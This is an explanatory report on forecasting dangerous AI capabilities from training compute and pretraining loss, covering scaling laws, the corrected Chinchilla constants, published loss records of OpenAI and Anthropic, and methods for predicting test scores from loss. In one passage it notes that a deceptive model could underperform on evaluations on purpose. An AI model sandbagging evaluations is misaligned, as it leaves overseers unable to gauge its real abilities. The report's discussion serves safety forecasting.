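# Predicting dangerous AI capabilities from training compute and pretraining loss

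## What is being predicted, and from what?

Companies that train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate in advance how well a new model will predict text, because prediction improves in a regular way as a developer uses more computation for training. Governments and safety researchers would like to use this regularity to forecast when a model will be able to help someone make a biological weapon, break into protected computer systems, or carry out AI research largely by itself. These abilities are very different from predicting text, so forecasting them this way takes several steps of inference.

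### Pretraining and post-training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Training has two stages. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the first, pretraining. The developer starts with random parameters and runs a sequence of text through the model, which assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A formula converts these probabilities into a penalty, which is large where the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the text slightly more probable, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which will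 continue any text but makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions.

Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, instead describes post-training as giving the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining. On either account, a measurement on the base model leaves out the effects of post-training.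 The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks such a measurement misses at least half the picture.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is a total and not a speed, though chip makers use a confusingly similar abbreviation for operations per second. For the usual kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

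C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The six comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The formula ignores some smaller computations, mainly those that relate each token to the others in its context, which stay minor as long as the context is not very long for the size of the model.

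Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the example run would take about 33,000 of these chips a week. It would take longer in practice, because chips run below their rated speed during training.

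In that example, C covers pretraining only. Conventions differ on whether to add the computation used for post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually took around 1% as much computation as pretraining, while a recital of the European Union's AI Act includes both. The choice matters more when developers use more computation for reinforcement learning.

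### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the average error of the base model when it predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The cost is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A word given probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At probability 0.9 the cost is only 0.11, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model pays heavily for ruling out something that then happens. Averaging over all T tokens in the test text gives the cross-entropy loss:

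L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

If a text had three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss would be (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11) / 3, or about 1.03 nats per token.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a blind choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, uses perplexity and loss interchangeably and describes pretraining as the training of a compressor. The compressor description is quite literal. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and Greene shows that the total loss over a text is the least storage from which anyone with the same model could recover the text exactly, so a better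 predictor produces a smaller file.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer and the test text, so figures from different developers are not directly comparable. Suppose one model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides a passage into 250 tokens, and the model's loss averages 2.0 nats per token. Another model's tokenizer divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and that model's loss averages 2.5 nats per token. Both models have a total loss of 500 nats on the passage, so they predict it equally well, even though the second has a higher loss per token. The choice of test text also matters because some text is easier to predict.

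### Power laws and effective compute

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a language model's loss falls in proportion to a negative power of compute, data or model size. The formula is L = (k/X)^α, where L is the loss, X is the resource, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. For the number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues fitted an α of about 0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's initial size, provided that data and training time are not limiting it.

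With an exponent that small, loss falls slowly as models grow. By the same formula, halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a developer can train a series of small, cheap models, draw the line through their results and extend it to predict the loss of a model that does not exist yet. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. The line cannot go on forever, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because loss has to level off somewhere above zero.

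Methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model than it did a few years earlier. Effective compute is meant to capture growth in compute and improvement in methods on one scale. Heim and Koessler define it as the training compute that would have been needed to reach a given performance without the better methods. If a new training recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe counts as 4 × 10²⁴ of effective compute relative to the old one. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early use of the idea. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, which together make a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

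Effective compute, unlike a count of operations, depends on the measure of performance used. A training recipe that cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of four may cut the compute needed to reach a given score on a programming test by a factor of two, or ten. Hernandez and Brown were unsure how far their figure of 25 held outside the area where they had measured it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, also includes the falling price of hardware in effective compute. Lower prices make compute cheaper but don't change the model that a given amount of compute produces, so this report adjusts only for better methods.

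### Dangerous capability thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Developers make the idea operational by writing thresholds into their safety policies. Each one describes something a model might be able to do, and a model that can do it requires stronger safeguards. (Some laws use a different device, a compute threshold, which applies to any model above a certain number of operations, whatever its abilities.)

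The clearest definition of a dangerous capability concerns cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model meets the Critical level in the company's policy if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in many systems with strong defences, without a human directing the individual steps. In September 2026 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The other two standard cases are biological weapons and automated AI research, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a threshold for each. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, summarises the research threshold as the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Automated research is harmful indirectly, because a company whose models speed up its own research may reach the other dangerous abilities sooner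 than it had prepared for, and with less human oversight.

People have to judge whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, because no test measures it directly, and informed people disagree. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, had access to much of Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

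Much of the evidence for such judgements comes from tests, but a good score does not show that a model would really help someone who wants to do harm. A model might do very well on a multiple-choice virology exam and still be of little use to a person who has no laboratory, cannot get the materials and does not notice when a step has failed. The important quantity is how much further this person gets with the model than with a search engine and a textbook, and an exam does not measure it. Similarly, a model that solves self-contained hacking puzzles may not be able to get through a network whose owners are watching it, and one that finishes set programming tasks may not speed up the work of a whole laboratory.

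Scores can also understate a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler note that small changes to a prompt's wording can change the result greatly, that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that a company, or a deceptive model, could underperform on purpose. How much harm a real ability leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, and what safeguards surround the model, a point that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

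### Why anyone wants a forecast

Safeguards take time to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on February 19, 2026, to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a user past a model's filters, in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It finished on October 6, ahead of schedule, but this one component still took more than seven months. At the end of November, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

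Testing cannot supply much of this lead time, because a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it. The notice can be short, as it was with Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence, at most some weeks old, that the upcoming model might reach the Critical level, and the company confirmed it on September 1. By the time such evidence arrives, the developer has already paid for much of the training, and someone could steal the model's parameters. Training compute is the only quantity discussed so far that is usually known before the run begins, which explains much of its appeal to regulators.

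At least one threshold already depends on what a developer expects. Zinner quotes a November 10, 2026 filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its AI research threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

### The chain of inference

A forecast that starts from compute and ends with a warning has to pass through these stages:

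compute → loss → test score → hazardous ability → date

Suppose a developer is planning the run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A scaling law fitted to smaller models predicts the loss, but the law may bend beyond the range of the fit, or a change in data or method may shift it. The developer must then predict a test score from the loss. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss is an average over all the tokens in the held-out text, including commas, and the answer to an exam question may depend on only a few tokens. Post-training then changes the score again. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, observe that loss is hard to translate into anything that matters to society, such as harms or effects on jobs, and that this is why people want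 forecasts of specific abilities.

The forecaster then has to infer a hazardous ability from the score, but exam scores are an imperfect measure of how much real help a model can give. Some abilities may also be emergent, meaning absent from weaker models, so there is no trend in those models to extend. The last step, predicting a date, also depends on how fast developers' budgets grow, how many chips they can buy, and how quickly methods improve.

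Each link has its own error, and because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, an ability that appears at a loss 5% lower than forecast needs 2.8 times the forecast compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, and methods don't improve, the ability arrives about nine months later than forecast. The following sections cover the links in order, starting with compute to loss.

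## How closely does training compute fix the pretraining loss?

Training compute predicts the loss well if the rest of the training method stays fixed, but poorly if the method changes. A company forecasting its own next model can test its planned method on small models first, but a regulator comparing models from different companies and years usually doesn't know how they were trained.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

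In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each resource. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute, where the compute exponent assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens. By their fits, most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times as large and train it on slightly less than twice as much text.

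Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They then tested this at a larger scale by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, reached a lower loss than Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

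Part of the disagreement came from how parameters were counted. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which reviews later attempts to reconcile the two results, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters in the embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers. These tables are a large share of a small model but a minor share of a big one, so leaving them out changes the slope of the trend. The same paper varied the Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that Chinchilla's advice still held.

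Hoffmann and colleagues also put parameters and tokens into one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite training data.

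The constants first published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the 2022 paper's plots and found that the published formula did not fit them. The stated uncertainty was also far too small. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early, and rounding them for publication added further error. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

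Take the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658
L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0316 ≈ 1.930 nats per token

Now give the developer ten times the compute. The result depends on where the extra compute goes:

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
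| Original run | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1.930 |
| Ten times the tokens | 70 billion | 150 trillion | 1.912 |
| 3.2 times as much of each | 221 billion | 47 trillion | 1.893 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 15 trillion | 1.885 |

The three larger runs use the same compute, but the best lowers the loss two and a half times as much as the worst. Growing the model and the text equally is not the best option here because the original model is already small for the amount of text. A company might still choose the worst option, since a small model is cheaper to run for customers. So even when the recipe is the same, someone who knows only the compute cannot work out the loss exactly.

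These are also long extrapolations from models of 16 billion parameters or fewer. The constants printed in 2022 give 1.857 for the original run instead of 1.930, a gap larger than the reduction in loss from ten times the compute. Better fitting only partly solves this problem. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a collection of training runs called Farseer, and the error far outside the fitted range was about three times the error inside it. A newer formula roughly halved the error inside the range but was little better far outside it. It was much more accurate there, however, when the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the runs.

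### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained a series of small models with the method it intended to use for GPT-4, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the curve

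L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the curve.

This is a strong result because the forecast extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in compute. But the conditions were favourable, since OpenAI controlled every run, used the same method throughout and tested every model on the same text. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, compute or training method, so nobody outside the company could have made the forecast or repeated it. A company also has less reason to publish a forecast that missed than one that succeeded.

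### What a better recipe is worth

A scaling law applies to one training recipe, which includes the network design, the choice of training text, the optimisation method and many related settings. Developers change all of these between models. Some changes are mundane, such as adjusting how much code goes into the training mix, an example Raschka mentions. A better recipe gives a lower loss for the same compute, so the old curve overestimates the loss.

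To measure the improvement, researchers train a series of models with each recipe and fit a curve to each series. They then choose a loss and read off how much compute each recipe needs to reach it. The ratio is the multiplier that converts ordinary compute into effective compute. Suppose the old recipe follows L = E + k₁C^(−γ) and the new one follows L = E + k₂C^(−γ). Setting the two losses equal gives

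C₁/C₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/γ)

The multiplier does not depend on the chosen loss, so it is the same at every scale. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and compute split optimally between parameters and tokens, γ is about 0.178. A recipe that cuts the reducible part of the loss by 10% therefore lowers the loss as much as training with 1.8 times the compute.

In that derivation, both recipes had the same exponent. Suppose instead that they perform equally well at some small scale, so that a test on small models would show no benefit from the new one. Above that scale, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.16 with the old recipe and as C^−0.18 with the new one. At 10,000 times the starting compute, the old recipe would need 3.2 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. At 100 million times, it would need 10 times as much.

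Something like this seems to have happened with the switch to transformers, the network design that nearly all current language models use and the most important change of recipe in the past fifteen years. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models to measure what each contributed. The ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformers' loss fell with a steeper exponent, while most of the other innovations did not change the exponent much. By extrapolating to the scale of modern models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain,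 most of it from the switch to transformers. Small models have therefore gained far less from a decade of research than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a toy model to show why this matters for forecasts. The conventional approach multiplies the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T, to get an index of capability. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which the index is min(A, T) × T. If A rises from 2 to 10, the index goes from 40 to 200 for a developer with T = 20, but stays at 1 for a developer with T = 1, who doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. If the real world is anything like this, a sudden improvement in algorithms, including one produced by automated research, would not have its full effect until somebody had the compute to match. The paper also offers a less comforting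 explanation of what Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time, and researchers short of compute might have looked for different improvements and found them.

### Frontier models under 10²⁶ operations

Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Grace, which found that gains from algorithms were about 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware in areas such as chess, physics simulation and logic problems. The share from algorithms now looks larger in language models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, while Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows roughly fourfold a year.

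In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He did so in an article covered by Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That limit is only about 16 times the compute of the example run above. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic with him, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that he cannot see their data.

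According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so the pretraining runs alone used less compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than the figure. He guessed that the pretraining methods new in 2026 increase effective compute about threefold.

Nesov also suspects that some Claude models are earlier base models that Anthropic trained for longer. If a company resumes an old run, it is unclear whether the new model's total should include the old operations. Compute used outside the training run raises a similar problem. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because a developer needs a great deal of it to try out ideas and produce synthetic training data. This compute can lower a later model's loss without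 appearing in the count for its training run.

### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026 outsiders had almost no loss figures for leading commercial models. OpenAI then published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as steep. This ratio is uncertain because the steeper line is fitted to only some of the 13 models, and METR puts the acceleration at between four and ten times.

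GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, and o3, from spring 2025, had almost the same loss, 0.902. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and the internal model reached 0.732. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' disclosures.

If compute grows fourfold every year and nothing else changes, including the training recipe, the reducible loss shrinks by about 22% a year with the exponent used above. Each year's drop is then smaller than the last, so the curve flattens. A steepening curve like this one requires faster growth in compute, better recipes or a change in the measurement.

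The increase in effective compute behind this drop is hard to estimate because it depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which cannot be determined from the published figures. With the same exponent, going from 0.902 to 0.761 takes 2.6 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero, and 11 times if it is 0.5. The exponent was fitted to a different kind of text, so neither number is an estimate of OpenAI's actual increase.

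Anthropic answered in December with its own curve:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
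| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's best model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but these figures can't be compared directly because the companies measure loss on different text and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which by itself lowers its loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes the tokenizer's effect, but a fair comparison would still need both companies to test on the same text.

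Rates of change are somewhat safer to compare. If a company keeps the same tokenizer, the length of its tokens scales all its losses by the same factor, which cancels when one loss is divided by another. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at a yearly rate of about 17% from April to November 2026, counting the internal models; the released models alone improved more slowly. This is a milder change than the sharp downward turn 机器之心 describes. OpenAI's loss fell by only 2 or 3% a year before its break and by about 18% a year after it, so the two companies may have been improving at similar speeds in 2026. The sevenfold ratio at OpenAI is large mainly because its base models had improved so little in the years before.

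### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that fits that pattern. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, while accumulating more computing capacity than its pretraining was using. A base model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the delayed improvements together and then train several larger models in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and a very large training run takes three or four, so there was enough time for one. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and argues that METR should have included it.

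The more worrying possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. McCandlish expects progress to quicken as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. The loss records are weak evidence that this has already happened. Both companies' models were improving quickly in 2026, which would make sense if AI tools were helping everyone, but a backlog at OpenAI combined with ordinary progress at Anthropic would look much the same. If the cause was a backlog, OpenAI's curve should flatten again once it runs out, whereas help from AI should continue and probably grow. Nine months of data after the break is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, and both could be true.

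The break could also be partly due to how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it could have exaggerated a break in 2026 but cannot have caused it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and produces fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was relative to GPT-4, so the early part of the curve would look too flat and the later part would look steeper by comparison.

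The set of held-out code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the results in roughly the same direction and could hardly create a break by itself. Ord also argues, more convincingly, that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may overstate how much they have improved at predicting text in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for their tokenizers. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that code alone explains the drop. However, a correlation across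 many developers' models does not rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted towards code.

Broad measures of ability did not speed up to match, which is another reason for doubt. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. On December 5, METR researchers proposed a hypothesis that would allow both trends to be real, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, which would affect the index but not the loss. METR presented the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

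OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted their losses against dates, not training compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better training recipes. Anthropic gives a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for "most" of its 2026 models, which is too loose to place any single model on such a chart.

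## Does a lower loss mean a better score on a given task?

Among models trained with the same recipe, a lower loss usually goes with a higher average score over many tests. Loss is much less closely linked to the score on any single test, and on some tests the score gets worse as the loss falls. This matters for safety because a warning about a dangerous capability concerns one ability, which even a good forecast of the average score may fail to predict.

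### Predicting a score in two steps

The usual method fits two curves to a series of small models. The first predicts a model's loss from its training compute, or from its parameters and training tokens. The second predicts its test score from its loss. To forecast a larger model's score, a researcher uses the first curve to estimate its loss and the second to convert that loss into a score. The loss can be the ordinary pretraining loss or the task loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the correct answers to the test questions. The task loss excludes text unrelated to the test.

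Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used the ordinary loss. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. The share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tests, lay close to the curve

Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the models. When the loss is high, the last term is tiny and the error stays near ε. As the loss falls, each further reduction of the same size lowers the error by more than the one before.

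Researchers forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset to within 0.05% of its true value, using runs that together took a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model. The forecast was off by 0.14% when the training data was C4, a set of English web pages, and by 2.94% when it was RefinedWeb, another web collection. Some of this precision was probably luck, because leaving the largest model out of the fit raised the RedPajama forecast's error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

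Forecasts for single tests were far worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% of the true value for RedPajama and by about 80% for the other two collections. If the forecast is off by 80%, a model that gets 30% of the questions wrong could be predicted to get 54% wrong. Averaging helps because overestimates on some tests cancel underestimates on others. The choice of tests also helped, because Gadre and colleagues kept only those of their 46 tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already scored ten or more points above guessing. That filter would have excluded a test of any dangerous capability that small models lack.

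*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the task loss at a much larger scale. Meta's largest test runs used 10²² FLOP, and the 405-billion-parameter flagship used 3,800 times as much. Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the curve from task loss to score. They had used more compute than the test runs, so they extended the curve to lower losses. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the flagship's actual score. This is the longest extrapolation of its kind, but Meta illustrated it with only this test.

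Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made the method cheap and tried it on eight tests. Their "ladder" of 16 models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, took about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to forecast. These are the misses, in percentage points:

| Test | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
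| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Four of the eight forecasts are good, especially given how little compute they took. But the worst miss is on ARC-Challenge, where Meta had done well, so success with one set of models does not guarantee success with another. Noise explains part of the difference in accuracy between tests. On some tests, a small model's loss fluctuates from one saved version to the next, and the size of this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in predicting score from loss. A forecaster can measure the fluctuation in advance to see which forecasts are likely to be less reliable.

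Bhagia and colleagues also predicted the task loss from compute alone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error in the predicted loss on MMLU's answers rose from 1.3% to 4.3%, although the errors on the two ARC tests happened to fall. A regulator who knows a model's compute but not its size would have to use this method.

### How a small error in the loss grows

Both Meta and Bhagia and colleagues used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, for the step from loss to score. Weak models guess, so the curve is flat at high losses. It is flat again at low losses, where scores approach 100%. In between it is steep, and there a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the score. For HellaSwag the fitted curve is

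Accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74 × (L − 0.77)))

The task loss L is in bits per byte of answer text. Suppose the forecast loss is 0.02 too high at three different places on the curve:

| Forecast loss | Actual loss | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| 0.77 | 0.75 | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.57 | 0.55 | 93.7% | 94.8% |

In the middle row, an error of less than 3% in the loss moves the score by 4.6 points, over four times as much as in the other rows. The ladder made a larger error on ARC-Challenge, where its forecast of the 13-billion-parameter model's loss was 9.4% too high. The same percentage error in the middle of the HellaSwag curve would produce a forecast of 62.5% for a model that actually scores 77%.

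The error looks smaller when expressed in compute. In this part of the curve, doubling the compute lowers the task loss by about 0.02 if parameters and tokens grow equally. The 4.6-point miss is therefore equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of two, or about half a year if training compute grows fourfold a year. A steep curve makes it hard to predict a particular model's score, but it does not by itself make it hard to predict roughly when models will pass a given score. Predicting the timing does require knowing where the steep part lies, and small models' scores contain no information about that if they all still score at chance.

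### Tests that do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the tests by what happens to the score as the loss falls:

| Pattern | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss |
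| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | Improves, but with large swings |
| Trendless | Shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat and then climbs steeply |

Inverse scaling can happen when the most likely continuation of a text is the wrong answer. A model that has learned a proverb thoroughly may give the usual ending even when the prompt asks for a different one, while a weaker model has less of a tendency to do so. On some tests, the score falls with scale and later recovers, so a downward trend among small models on a hacking test, for example, would be weak evidence that larger models will lack the skill.

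The figure of 39% should not be read as the general share of predictable abilities. The 46 tests include the ones that Gadre and colleagues had set aside because small models were too close to guessing. The breakthrough tests count as irregular even though a sigmoid describes them, and a sigmoid is what Meta and Bhagia and colleagues fitted. What makes these tests hard to forecast is that the flat part gives no hint of when the climb will begin. (Whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring is the subject of the next section.)

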